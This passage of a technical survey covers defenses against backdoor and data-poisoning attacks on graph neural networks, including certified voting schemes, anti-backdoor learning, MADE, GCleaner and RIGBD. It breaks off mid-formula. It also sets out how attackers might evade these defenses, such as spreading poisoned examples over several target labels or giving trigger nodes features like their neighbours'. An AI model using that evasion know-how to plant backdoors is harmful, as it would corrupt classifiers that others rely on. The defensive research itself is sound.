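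BagFlip includes labels by treating the label of a training example as one more feature, flipping it at random like the others, and extending the recurrence to count it. The same step would work for graphs, with one extra changed position per poisoned graph. Labels would need milder noise than node pairs, so the defender would have to count matching labels separately, which would make the calculation longer but not fundamentally harder.

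Adding noise to the labels makes the models less accurate. If the labels received as much noise as the node pairs, each would be correct only about 55% of the time, and a model could learn very little from 50 such graphs. If training instead kept each label with probability 0.8, then with ten poisoned graphs on MUTAG, certification would require a vote share of about 99% to cover the flipped labels, and more to cover any changed edges. A thousand models, each trained on 50 molecules with about ten wrong labels, are unlikely to agree that closely.

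BagFlip's own results support this. When the attacker could change only labels, plain bagging did better than BagFlip on MNIST, because BagFlip's random label flips during training reduced accuracy. On the task of telling ones from sevens, BagFlip certified predictions against backdoors with label changes for 46% of test images when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and for 4% when 1% was poisoned. But the attacker in that test could make only one change per training example, to either a pixel or the label, and a label-flipping backdoor has to change both.

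## Certifying training by dividing every training graph

The hash division that protects a test graph can also protect training data. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Jiate Li and colleagues introduce PGNNCert, which divides every training graph as well as the test graph and trains a separate classifier on each part. Changing one edge in the training data alters one classifier, and so at most one vote. The guarantee is deterministic, but this training-time certificate assumes that the test graph does not change.

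### One classifier for each part

The defender does the following:

1. Divide every training graph into S subgraphs by hashing the identifiers of its nodes, and give each subgraph the label of the whole graph.
2. Collect the first subgraphs of all the graphs into one training set, the second subgraphs into another, and so on.
3. Train one classifier on each of the S sets.
4. Divide the test graph in the same way, let classifier i label subgraph i, and return the label with the most votes.

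Suppose Ada's network is now a training graph with the label "fake", and S is three. With the same hash as before, an attacker who connects Dan and Eve adds an edge only to the first set. The other two sets stay the same, so training on them gives the same two classifiers, provided the defender fixes the random seeds. GNNCert instead trains one base classifier on all the pieces, so the new edge could change every vote.

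### How many classifiers a set of edits can change

If the edits change at most p classifiers, the label survives whenever p ≤ ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋, the same vote margin as for a divided test graph. The rest of the proof bounds p. Under edge-centred division, which assigns each edge to one subgraph,

p ≤ e + e_v + e_x.

Here e is the number of edges added or deleted between existing nodes, e_v is the number of edges attached to added or deleted nodes, and e_x is the number of edges attached to nodes with edited features. Each count is a total over all the training graphs.

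The last two terms hold because a node with no edges in a subgraph is isolated there and sends no messages. For graph classification, the defender also removes isolated nodes from every subgraph to keep them out of the readout.

Node-centred division hashes only the sender of each directed edge, as Li and Wang do for test graphs. If v is the number of added or deleted nodes and x is the number of nodes with edited features, the bound for graph classification is again p ≤ e + v + x. For node classification, the bound is 2e + v + x, because the two directions of an edge can fall in different subgraphs.

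The bound on features has a gap for node classification. A labelled node appears in all S subgraphs and its features affect the training loss in each, so editing them can change every classifier. The theorem rules out adding or deleting labelled nodes but not editing their features. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the feature certificate works only for graph classification.

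### Accuracy and certificates with 60 subgraphs

Jiate Li and colleagues used 60 subgraphs for graph classification, so even a unanimous vote certifies a label against at most 30 changes, or 29 if the label loses ties. The next table shows the accuracy of graph convolutional networks trained on clean data. Its second column is the average number of edges per graph divided by 60.

| Dataset | Edges per subgraph | No defense | Edge-centred | Node-centred |
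|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| PROTEINS | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| DD | 12 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The largest loss is 11 points, on AIDS, though edge-centred division lost only three points there with two other types of GNN. An average AIDS molecule has 16 bonds, so edge-centred division leaves at least 44 of its 60 subgraphs empty. The votes on those subgraphs depend only on what each classifier learned to predict for an empty graph.

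Certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of changed edges grows. The baseline is bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of whole graphs.

| Dataset | Method | 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Bagging | 0.756 | 0.205 | 0 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | Edge-centred | 0.744 | 0.518 | 0.260 | 0 |
| PROTEINS | Node-centred | 0.778 | 0.474 | 0.102 | 0 |
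| DD | Bagging | 0.785 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | Edge-centred | 0.792 | 0.578 | 0.330 | 0.063 |
| DD | Node-centred | 0.771 | 0.344 | 0.006 | 0 |

(The edge-centred accuracy on PROTEINS without any changes is 0.744 here and 0.81 in the previous table. Jiate Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

Measuring attacks by the number of changed edges puts bagging at a disadvantage. Its certificate limits the number of poisoned graphs, so five changed edges use up the most of that limit when they lie in five different graphs. But a certificate that covers five poisoned graphs holds even if the attacker rewrites them completely, including their labels. A backdoor makes many edits in each graph it poisons, so for such an attack the comparison could favor bagging.

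The PROTEINS certificates are also weak in absolute terms. Always predicting the larger class would be right about 60% of the time, however many edges were changed, and PGNNCert's certified accuracy is already below that at five edges. A test on CIFAR-10 photographs converted to graphs is more convincing, because the dataset has ten classes and a constant prediction would be right only about 10% of the time. In that test, edge-centred division was 59.6% accurate and certified 48.2% of test graphs against three changed edges, but only 10.7% against five.

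For node classification, Gosch and colleagues ran the kind of control that Kato and colleagues' experiments lacked. They compared node-centred PGNNCert, with 60 subgraphs, to an ordinary neural network that ignores edges and is therefore immune to changes in them. PGNNCert's certified accuracy was lower on every dataset they tried because of sparsity. On Cora-ML, a citation graph, simple edge division into more than about 30 parts made the voting classifier less accurate than the network that ignores edges.

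### The edits in an ordinary backdoor

These limits are far below what a standard backdoor requires. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of Twitter's 987 training graphs, or up to 49, with a 13-node trigger. Each trigger can change 78 node pairs, so the attack can make 49 × 78 = 3,822 changes. With 60 subgraphs, the limit can be no higher than 30 changes, less than a hundredth of that number.

Counting only the pairs that a trigger changes does not help much. At the published densities, a trigger changes about 38 of its 78 pairs, so a single poisoned graph still accounts for more than 30 changes. If the hash function spreads these changes evenly, one poisoned graph alters about 28 of the 60 training sets and two alter about 43. All 49 poisoned graphs together would almost certainly alter every set.

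Within the limit of 30, the theorem covers a three-node trigger in ten training graphs, a five-node trigger in three, or an eight-node trigger in one, provided that the attacker does not change the labels.

In their only experiment with an actual attack, Jiate Li and colleagues used Metattack, which tries to lower a node classifier's overall accuracy. They did not test a backdoor. With 40 changes, more than the certificate covers, accuracy on Cora-ML fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. Gosch and colleagues got a similar result with their own voting defense, but point out that nobody has yet developed a poisoning attack tailored to this kind of vote.

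### Triggers on the same nodes in every graph

The theorem counts the same edit in two training graphs as two changes, which is too pessimistic if the trigger uses nodes with the same identifiers in each graph. The hash depends on the identifiers of the two nodes and not on the graph, so an edge between nodes 4 and 5 always goes to the same training set. An attacker who connects them in 500 graphs alters only one classifier.

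The condition on the vote margin depends only on the number of altered classifiers, so a defender can use a smaller count when the attacker's trigger is limited to T fixed nodes. Under edge-centred division, such a trigger can reach at most T(T−1)/2 training sets. Under node-centred division, each subgraph keeps only the nodes of one group, so rewiring the trigger nodes has an effect only in groups that contain at least two of them. There can be at most T/2 such groups. If the trigger also edits features, it can reach up to T groups.

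The next table compares these counts with the theorem's counts for 49 poisoned graphs and 60 subgraphs. The last three columns hold for any number of poisoned graphs.

| Trigger | Theorem's count, edges only | Fixed nodes, edge-centred, edges only | Fixed nodes, node-centred, edges only | Fixed nodes, node-centred, edges and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nodes | 490 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 nodes | 1,372 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
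| 13 nodes | 3,822 | 60 (all) | 6 | 13 |

If the nodes are fixed, a node-centred certificate could cover even the 13-node trigger. These counts are inferred from how the division works and do not appear in the PGNNCert paper. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) is a precedent for other data. It divides the features of a dataset among several classifiers and certifies predictions when an attacker controls a few features in every training and test example.

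Zhang and colleagues' attack does not meet the condition, because it draws new trigger nodes at random in each graph. The condition is more plausibly met on a platform with permanent account numbers, where an attacker controls a few accounts that appear in many users' networks. Under node-centred division, T such accounts can alter at most T classifiers, however many networks they join or connections they make. An attacker who can open more than 30 accounts would still exceed the limit.

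### Adding the trigger in the test graph

A backdoor also changes the test graph, which PGNNCert's theorem does not allow, but PGNNCert's construction makes the theorem easy to extend. Classifier i votes only on subgraph i, so its vote can change only if the attack alters training set i or test subgraph i. If the attack alters a training sets and b test subgraphs, at most a + b votes change, and the predicted label stays the same if a + b is within the vote margin. This would be a joint certificate, again provided that the labels are correct. It is also an inference, which Jiate Li and colleagues do not draw.

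With 60 unanimous votes for a label that wins ties, the budget of 30 covers a five-node trigger in the test graph and in two training graphs. If the trigger uses the same identifiers in every graph, the test graph uses no more of the budget, because the trigger there affects only subgraphs whose classifiers were already altered during training.

### One flipped label reaches every classifier

Most backdoor attacks on graph classifiers flip the labels of the graphs they poison. PGNNCert gives every subgraph the label of its original graph, so if the attacker changes the label of Ada's network from "fake" to "genuine", the labels of all its subgraphs change. With S = 60, one flipped label alters all 60 training sets, twice as many as the certificate can tolerate. This conclusion follows from the definitions given by Jiate Li and colleagues, who do not discuss label flipping themselves. Gosch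 and colleagues also note that the method does not certify against label flipping.

The same reasoning applies to a malicious user who submits a new training graph. If the graph has more than a few hundred edges, every training set will probably contain part of it.

For node classification, Gosch and colleagues close the gap by dividing the labels as well as the edges. Each classifier trains only on its own share of the labels, so a flipped label affects only one classifier. However, this leaves each classifier with few labels. On Cora-ML, 80 classifiers share 843 labels, so each has about ten to cover seven classes, and accuracy falls from 79% to about 40%. To recover accuracy, each classifier generates extra labels from its own share. It first spreads the known labels to neighbouring nodes, then trains a GNN and adds the GNN's most confident predictions as labels. Against flipped labels,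 this restored accuracy to between 70% and 80% on most datasets.

They add artificial edges in a similar way, by connecting nodes that a first GNN assigns to the same class. Certifying against both kinds of change remains hard. On the smaller datasets, they could use only about ten classifiers, which gave almost no protection against even one poisoned label or edge.

Their division also does not depend on node numbering, because it hashes node features instead of identifiers. But it assumes that the attacker cannot edit those features, so it would not suit the Twitter graphs, where a node's only feature is its number of connections, which changes with the edges.

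Two other certificates do not use a vote. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers flipped node labels, and *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers poisoned node features. Both analyse idealised networks of infinite width, for which the result of training has a known mathematical form. According to Gosch and colleagues, the label certificate can handle at most 100 to 200 training labels.

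### Dividing the dataset instead of the graphs

For graph classification, dividing the labels among classifiers allows a simpler design. If only one classifier may see a training graph's label, only that classifier can learn from the graph, so the defender can assign each graph whole to one classifier. A poisoned graph then affects only one classifier, regardless of the size of its trigger or whether its label is wrong.

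This still leaves the trigger in the test graph, which every classifier receives whole. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, solve that problem for images and malware. They are the team behind BagFlip, but PECAN uses no random noise. It works as follows:

1. Hash each training example to one of n separate training sets, and train a classifier on each.
2. For each classifier, use an existing test-time certificate to check whether any allowed trigger could change its prediction for the test input.
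3. Treat the classifiers that fail this check as votes the attacker may control.

Let N₁ be the number of certified votes for the leading label, N₂ the number for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of classifiers that failed the check. In the worst case, all N₃ vote for the runner-up, and each poisoned classifier switches to it as well. The prediction therefore survives up to

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋

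added or deleted training examples. Suppose 20 classifiers judge Ada's network, with 15 certified votes for "fake", two for "genuine" and three failures. If "fake" wins ties, r is five. Five poisoned classifiers would bring the count to ten votes each, and "fake" would still win. Modifying an example counts as one deletion and one addition, because the altered example may hash to a different set.

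With three or more labels, N₂ must be the largest number of certified votes for any label other than the leader. PECAN's definition picks the runner-up before the check, which can make r too large. Suppose the leader has 30 certified votes, the runner-up has ten uncertified votes, and a third label has nine certified votes. The formula gives r = 10, but the third label can win after six changes.

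The guarantee also holds when the defender has only the poisoned data and the triggered input.

Yuhao Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a software dataset with 600,000 training examples. The attack poisoned 0.1% of them and changed three features in each malicious test program. PECAN used 3,000 classifiers and abstained whenever it could not certify a label. All the models in the table learned from poisoned data.

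| Defense | Attack success rate | Abstentions on triggered malware | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | none | 98.4% |
| Divided training set only | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| Test-time certificate only | 6.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| PECAN, forced to answer | 25.5% | none | 89.2% |

Fewer attacks succeeded against PECAN than against either of its components alone, but mostly because it abstained. It also abstained on 56% of the clean test programs. When it could not abstain, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

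### What PECAN would need on graphs

PECAN appears to have no published version for graphs. In principle, the test-time certificates for divided graphs could replace the ones it uses for malware. Each classifier would then itself be a vote over subgraphs of the test graph.

To withstand the 49 poisoned graphs of the Twitter attack, the defender would need at least 99 classifiers, all certified and in agreement, which leaves about ten training graphs for each. This assumes that the defender assigns graphs to classifiers by a fixed number that the attacker cannot change. Under PECAN's own rule, where each modified graph counts twice, the defender would need about 197 classifiers with five graphs each.

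Every classifier must also withstand the 13-node trigger in the test graph. With node-centred division into 30 subgraphs, the trigger can change 13 votes, so at least 28 of the 30 must agree. Each vote would come from a model trained on ten networks or fewer and would be based on about two of the test network's 63 accounts.

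## Anti-backdoor learning and masked unlearning on graphs

A defender who gives up provable robustness can train one model on all the data and try to keep it from learning the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL; Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) does this for images. It first isolates a few training examples that are probably poisoned, then unlearns them by training the model to stop giving them their labels. ABL needs no clean data or knowledge of the attack, but the defender has to control the training.

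### Models learn the trigger first

ABL relies on the training loss, which is high when the model gives an example's label a low probability. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Yige Li and colleagues tested nine attacks, each time poisoning 10% of the training photographs in CIFAR-10. With every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned photographs than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned photographs was almost zero after two passes through the data. Poisoned photographs are easier to learn because the trigger alone predicts their label, while many clean photographs are hard to classify.

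Deleting the images with the lowest loss does not solve the problem. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and some attacks succeed with only 50 poisoned images. Later in training, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore changes the loss function to keep the two groups apart. Let ℓ be the loss of one example and γ a threshold. The first stage minimises

L₁ = average over all examples of sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ.

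When an example's loss is above γ, the sign is +1 and training lowers the loss as usual. When the loss is below γ, the sign is −1 and training raises it back towards γ, a step called local gradient ascent. This keeps clean losses from falling far, but poisoned losses drop so quickly that Yige Li and colleagues expect them to fall past γ anyway. After 20 passes, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest losses.

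The second stage minimises

L₂ = average loss of the remaining examples − average loss of the isolated examples.

Because of the minus sign, training now raises the loss of the isolated examples, with no limit on how high it can go. The experiments included 60 passes of ordinary training on all the data between the two stages to recover accuracy.

If γ is too large, the model learns the clean data poorly, and if it is too small, the two groups overlap. Yige Li and colleagues used 0.5. At that value, all the CIFAR-10 images isolated in the test against BadNets, an attack that stamps a fixed pattern on images, were poisoned ones. With γ at zero, which amounts to ordinary training, only 26% were.

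### Five training losses

Suppose the training data consists of five users' networks, and only Eve's is poisoned. Partway through the first stage, with γ at 0.5, the losses are as follows:

| Network | Loss | Sign | Effect of the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 1.2 | + | lowers the loss |
| Ben's | 0.9 | + | lowers the loss |
| Cleo's | 0.7 | + | lowers the loss |
| Dan's | 0.4 | − | raises the loss |
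| Eve's | 0.1 | − | raises the loss |

L₁ is (1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1) / 5 = 0.46. If the defender stops here and isolates one network, it will be Eve's. The other four have an average loss of 0.8, so L₂ starts at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. At a loss of 0.1, the model gives Eve's label a probability of about 90%. If unlearning raises her loss to 2.0, that probability falls to about 14% and L₂ falls to −1.2.

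If Ben's network had also been poisoned, its loss of 0.9 would have kept it in the clean group, and the model would have continued to learn the trigger in the second stage.

### Why isolating 1% can be enough

ABL almost always leaves some poisoned examples in the group it treats as clean. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the defender isolates 1%, at least 90% of the poisoned examples remain in that group. Yige Li and colleagues argue that this matters little because the trigger is tied to a single label, so a few isolated examples are enough to break the link between them.

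The formula for L₂ supports them. It subtracts one average from another, so the small isolated group carries as much weight as everything else together. In the remaining 99% of the data, one example in eleven is poisoned. The push to forget the trigger therefore has about eleven times the weight of the push to learn it. If half the data is poisoned, the ratio drops to about two to one, and at 70% it is 1.4 to one. (These ratios are calculated from the formula and assume that every isolated example is poisoned.)

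When half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) cut the success rates of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. With 70% poisoned, the rates after ABL ranged from 5% to 69%. The unlearning step is essential when ABL isolates few examples. In the BadNets test, Yige Li and colleagues isolated 1% of the images. The attack still succeeded every time when they deleted those images and retrained from scratch, but unlearning the same images cut its success rate to 3%.

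Across ten attacks that each poisoned 10% of the data, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. With ABL, clean accuracy averaged 85%, compared with 84% for undefended models trained on the same poisoned data and 89% for a model trained on clean data.

Graph datasets leave much less room for error. One percent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, while one percent of an 80% training split of ENZYMES, a set of 600 proteins, is about five graphs.

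### Does the same happen with graphs?

*MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024) compared the losses of clean and poisoned graphs over the first ten epochs of training on PROTEINS. It found no significant difference in how fast the two fell, and concluded that loss alone is a poor way to tell poisoned graphs from clean ones.

The results of their own isolation test were more mixed. They poisoned 10% of each dataset with GTA and isolated 10% of the graphs with ABL, so random picks would be right 10% of the time. The share of isolated graphs that were poisoned was 93% on ENZYMES, 90% on PROTEINS, 34% on AIDS and 10% on PROTEINS_full, a version of PROTEINS with more node features. ABL therefore worked well on the dataset whose loss curves looked so similar. This can happen because two average curves can lie close together even when the lowest individual losses belong mostly to poisoned graphs.

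Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *LoSplit* that, in node classification, the loss of poisoned nodes falls early in training. The loss of nearby clean nodes of the same class then falls too, and the losses of the two groups overlap. They attribute this spread to message passing. Their defense therefore separates the nodes at the training epoch where the losses differ most. It then unlearns the suspected nodes by giving them random labels and applying gradient ascent.

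In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) contradict themselves about how quickly models learn backdoors. They base their defense on the observation that models learn poisoned graphs much faster than clean ones, but they attribute the weak results of anti-backdoor learning (ABL) to models being less likely to learn graph triggers quickly.

### ABL as a baseline

Several papers on graph defenses use ABL as a baseline. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) and Jiale Zhang and colleagues cover graph classification, while *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers node classification. Besides familiar attacks, Pan and colleagues test SPEAR, which changes the features of existing nodes but not the edges. The table averages each paper's results over four datasets, and all the models were trained on poisoned data.

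| Source | Attacks | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, ABL | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiale Zhang and colleagues | four, on graphs | 90% | 25% | 76% | 72% |
| *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* | three, on graphs | 86% | 22% | 78% | 66% |
| Pan and colleagues | GTA, on nodes | 97% | 32% | 69% | 68% |
| Pan and colleagues | UGBA, on nodes | 99% | 41% | 69% | 68% |
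| Pan and colleagues | DPGBA, on nodes | 98% | 86% | 69% | 67% |
| Pan and colleagues | SPEAR, on nodes | 97% | 76% | 70% | 68% |

On graph classification, ABL stops most attacks but can greatly reduce accuracy. On node classification, it reduces accuracy only slightly but does little to stop DPGBA, whose triggers resemble the clean data.

The two graph-classification papers report conflicting results for ABL. Both use the same type of GNN, poisoning rate and trigger size, and their COLLAB figures for two of the attacks are identical. But for GTA on AIDS, Jiale Zhang and colleagues report that ABL left an attack success rate of 55% and a clean accuracy of 95%, while *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* reports 10% and 82.5%. That last accuracy is close to the roughly 80% that a classifier would get by always choosing the larger class. The second team's version may have unlearned more aggressively, which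 would lower both numbers. Whatever the cause, a single ABL baseline is weak evidence of how a well-tuned version would perform.

### How MADE isolates suspect graphs

MADE has the same requirements as ABL but adds a second signal. Lin and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes joined by each edge, then average it over the graph. In the AIDS dataset, clean graphs scored 0.98 on average and graphs poisoned by GTA scored 0.85. The gaps in the other three datasets were similar.

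The defender isolates graphs whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean. If this yields too few, the defender adds the graphs with the lowest loss after a short period of ordinary training. The graphs with the highest loss become the clean set. Lin and colleagues dropped ABL's sign function because it can keep graph models from converging.

In the test described above, this raised the share of isolated graphs that were poisoned from 34% to 82% on AIDS and from 10% to 92% on PROTEINS_full. On the other two datasets, the share reached 94%. Nearly all of the improvement on AIDS came from similarity, which reached 81% by itself, compared with 38% for loss alone.

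These results depend on the attack. GTA generates new features for its trigger nodes, which makes them unlike their neighbours. SBA only rewires existing nodes, so its trigger nodes would differ much less from their neighbours in a graph whose nodes have similar features. Lin and colleagues' main tests on graph classification use only GTA.

### What the masks do

Most of a poisoned graph is usually clean. When Lin and colleagues unlearned whole graphs on PROTEINS, removing the trigger's influence completely cost more than 15 points of accuracy. MADE therefore tries to weaken only the trigger. In each round of message passing, it does the following:

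1. A small trained layer converts each node's vector into a second vector, the projection.
2. Each node receives a score, the average cosine similarity between its projection and those of its neighbours.
3. The 90% of nodes with the highest scores count as clean, and edges between two clean nodes keep their full weight.
4. Every other edge gets a weight equal to the similarity of its two ends' projections.

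If Eve is a suspect and her projection has a similarity of 0.1 to Ada's, messages between them shrink to a tenth of their original size. The model masks graphs in the same way after training, so the masks also act on triggers at test time.

The masks change only the structure the model uses. A node's similarity to itself is always one, so the masks do not single out a trigger node's own features, and these can still reach the readout.

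The 90% setting also limits how much of a trigger the masks can weaken. In an average AIDS molecule of 16 atoms, only one or two count as suspects. With a five-node trigger, at least three trigger nodes would count as clean and keep their edges to one another at full weight. Lin and colleagues do not report how the defense performs as triggers grow.

For node classification, MADE compares the predicted labels of a node and its neighbours rather than their features. It then cuts every edge connected to a suspect node.

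### The unlearning objective

For an isolated graph, MADE minimises the probability that the model gives to the graph's training label. For a graph in the clean set, it minimises

cross-entropy loss + λ × distance between the outputs with and without masks,

where λ is 5. The second term discourages masks that change the model's output on clean graphs.

MADE unlearns more gently than ABL because it minimizes the label's probability instead of the negative loss. Once the model gives the label a probability of 1%, MADE's objective can barely decrease further. Under ABL, reducing that probability to 0.01% would lower the objective by another 4.6, so training keeps reducing it.

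Lin and colleagues attribute MADE's better accuracy to its masks. As evidence, they trained ABL and MADE on the same isolated graphs, and ABL again removed the backdoor but lost much more accuracy than MADE. However, the two methods also use different loss functions, so the test does not show which difference explains the accuracy gap.

### Attack success and accuracy under MADE

The next table shows Lin and colleagues' results, averaged over three types of GNN. The attack poisoned 10% of the training data. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both for models trained on poisoned data.

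| Dataset | Attack | No defense | ABL | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | GTA | 99.9% / 96.4% | 33.0% / 90.1% | 2.7% / 93.9% |
| PROTEINS | GTA | 100% / 68.4% | 46.4% / 48.6% | 0% / 71.8% |
| PROTEINS_full | GTA | 98.3% / 71.6% | 40.5% / 50.7% | 0% / 69.5% |
| ENZYMES | GTA | 100% / 35.6% | 26.7% / 16.7% | 0% / 39.6% |
| Cora | UGBA | 90.3% / 80.4% | 67.7% / 74.5% | 1.7% / 76.4% |
| PubMed | UGBA | 82.6% / 81.7% | 61.2% / 70.5% | 3.3% / 79.5% |
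| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 64.8% / 62.1% | 12.6% / 35.5% | 0.02% / 59.7% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 85.3% / 44.0% | 23.1% / 28.3% | 0.3% / 41.0% |

MADE nearly eliminated both attacks, and average accuracy never fell by more than four points. Individual models sometimes lost more; on Cora, the accuracy of one type of GNN fell from 79% to 65%.

Some results in the ABL column come from models that failed to train. ENZYMES has six classes, and ABL's accuracy there was 16.67% with every type of GNN. A model that gave every protein the same label would get that score if the classes were equally common. Two of the GNNs had an attack success rate of exactly 40% over five runs, which would happen if the label the model always predicted was the target label in two of the runs. MADE beat this version of ABL easily, but its margin over a working version would probably be smaller.

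As with certified backdoor accuracy, a model can reach an attack success rate of zero by never predicting the target label. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that earlier graph defenses mainly tried to keep the model from assigning triggered nodes the target label, and aims for the harder goal of restoring the label they had before the attack. Lin and colleagues' definition of success also requires only that the label differ from the target.

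### Repairing a model after training

GCleaner, a two-stage defense by Jiale Zhang and colleagues, starts from a model that somebody else has already trained. The defender never sees the poisoned training data but needs access to the model's weights and a few clean graphs, by default 3% of the data.

The method first builds a substitute for the unknown trigger. An explanation tool finds the nodes in each clean graph that matter least to the prediction, and a generator replaces them with trigger nodes. The generator learns to make different graphs look alike to the model, because a real trigger does the same. In backdoored models, the average similarity between graphs was 0.42 to 0.50 without the trigger and 0.79 to 0.91 with it.

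The defender then makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it on the clean graphs and freezes it as a teacher. The original model, the student, learns to minimise

(difference between its outputs with and without the substitute trigger)² + (difference between its output and the teacher's on clean graphs)².

Another term compares which parts of the graph the student attends to with and without the trigger. GCleaner trains the model to ignore the trigger instead of pushing the model away from a label, as ABL does, so the defender doesn't need to know the target label.

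Averaged over four attacks and four datasets, attack success fell from 90% to 4% and clean accuracy from 76% to 75%. The Bitcoin results are weak evidence, though, because about 72% of those graphs belong to one class. A model that always chose that class would beat the repaired model's 68% accuracy and have an attack success rate of zero.

GCleaner and MADE performed similarly on AIDS, the one dataset that both teams attacked with GTA. GCleaner left an attack success rate of 2% and an accuracy of 95%, and MADE averaged 3% and 94%. These results don't show which defense is better, because the two tests used different GNNs and poisoning rates. The choice depends more on whether the defender trains the model, since MADE suits a platform that trains its own model on data it cannot trust and GCleaner suits a company that receives a finished one.

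With only 1% clean data, GCleaner kept attack success below 10%. When Jiale Zhang and colleagues repaired the model trained on the AIDS dataset with graphs from other datasets, attack success was 9% to 13% and accuracy fell to between 88% and 93%. The defense in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* also uses a fine-tuned teacher and 3% clean data, but it aligns the student's inner layers with the teacher's instead of reconstructing a trigger. It reduced attack success to at most 3.5% and lowered accuracy by less than two points on average.

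### When isolation goes wrong

**Clean graphs in the isolated set.** Isolating more of the data catches more poisoned graphs but also more clean ones. On AIDS with 10% poisoned, isolating 5% gave MADE a set that was 90% poisoned but included fewer than half of the poisoned graphs. Isolating 20% caught 95% of them, but more than half of the set was then clean. (These figures assume that the precision and recall headings in Lin and colleagues' table are swapped. As printed, MADE would find 90% of the poisoned graphs by isolating 5% of the data, which is impossible when 10% is poisoned.)

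Unlearning clean examples reduces accuracy. Pan and colleagues' defense flags nodes whose features fit poorly with their neighbourhood, and limits this loss by unlearning nodes less strongly when they are less clearly poisoned. Without that weighting, accuracy on OGB-arxiv was two to five points lower.

ABL can tolerate many poisoned graphs in the clean set if the examples it isolates are truly poisoned, but that condition may fail when poison is rare. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL still kept the success rates of six attacks below 14%. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested ABL at a lower rate, also on images. ABL isolated 95% and 93% of the poisoned images for two attacks that poisoned 5% of the data, but only 2% and 1% when they poisoned 0.3%. Lin and colleagues tested MADE at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, and attack success stayed below 8% throughout.

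Some attackers plant triggers only in examples that already belong to the target class, so they don't need to flip any labels. ABL defended almost perfectly against two such attacks on images, but the graph tests above give little evidence about whether these attacks can be stopped on graphs. Lin and colleagues define the attack as one that flips labels. Their method for nodes also looks for predicted labels that are inconsistent with the neighbourhood, and an unflipped label may be consistent with it.

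Unlearning is riskier in this case too. If an account really is genuine, training the model away from "genuine" on that account's network teaches it something false. But if the attacker has relabelled a fake account's network "genuine", the same step also corrects what the model learned from the clean part of the network.

In *DShield*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that existing defenses cannot stop both kinds of attack on nodes. Their defense trains one model without labels and another with them, removes nodes on which the two disagree or whose features the second model overemphasises, and then trains again. On Cora, it reduced attack success to 1.3% with a clean accuracy of 82%, while the next-best defense reduced attack success to 54.5%.

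### Attacks designed against these defenses

Yige Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high to avoid isolation, but did not know how to do so without controlling the training. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) has since found a way on images by spreading the poisoned examples over several target labels. Their loss fell rapidly only when there was one target label, and with ten it was higher than the loss on clean examples.

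Jiale Zhang and colleagues tested GCleaner against an attacker who controls the training and makes triggered graphs look different from one another. The attacker could not keep both attack success and clean accuracy high, but the researchers concede that GCleaner cannot fully remove such a backdoor, because the substitute trigger no longer resembles the real one. Yu and colleagues report that DShield withstood five attacks that were either designed with knowledge of it or mixed flipped and unflipped labels.

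Lin and colleagues report no attack designed against MADE. For graph classification, an obvious one to try would be a version of GTA that gives trigger nodes features similar to their neighbours', as UGBA does in node classification. This would weaken the signal MADE uses to isolate poisoned graphs and could raise the trigger nodes' scores when MADE builds its masks.

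## Finding poisoned nodes by dropping edges at random

Attacks on node classifiers usually connect a trigger to its victim with an edge. Removing that edge cuts the trigger off from the victim, so a backdoored model's prediction for the victim should change sharply. RIGBD (Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense), by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, uses this change to find poisoned nodes, whereas anti-backdoor learning uses the training loss.

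The defender has one large graph in which some nodes carry triggers and false labels, but does not know which nodes they are or what the target label is. RIGBD has three stages:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph as it stands, so that the model learns the backdoor.
2. Delete each edge with probability β and record the model's new predictions. Do this K times, starting from the full graph each time, and score every labelled node by how far its prediction moves.
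3. Train a second GNN, lowering its confidence in the target label on the nodes with the highest scores.

By default, β is 0.5 and K is 20.

### Scoring a node

Let pᵢ be the label probabilities that the model gives node i on the full graph, and pᵢᵏ the probabilities in round k. The score is

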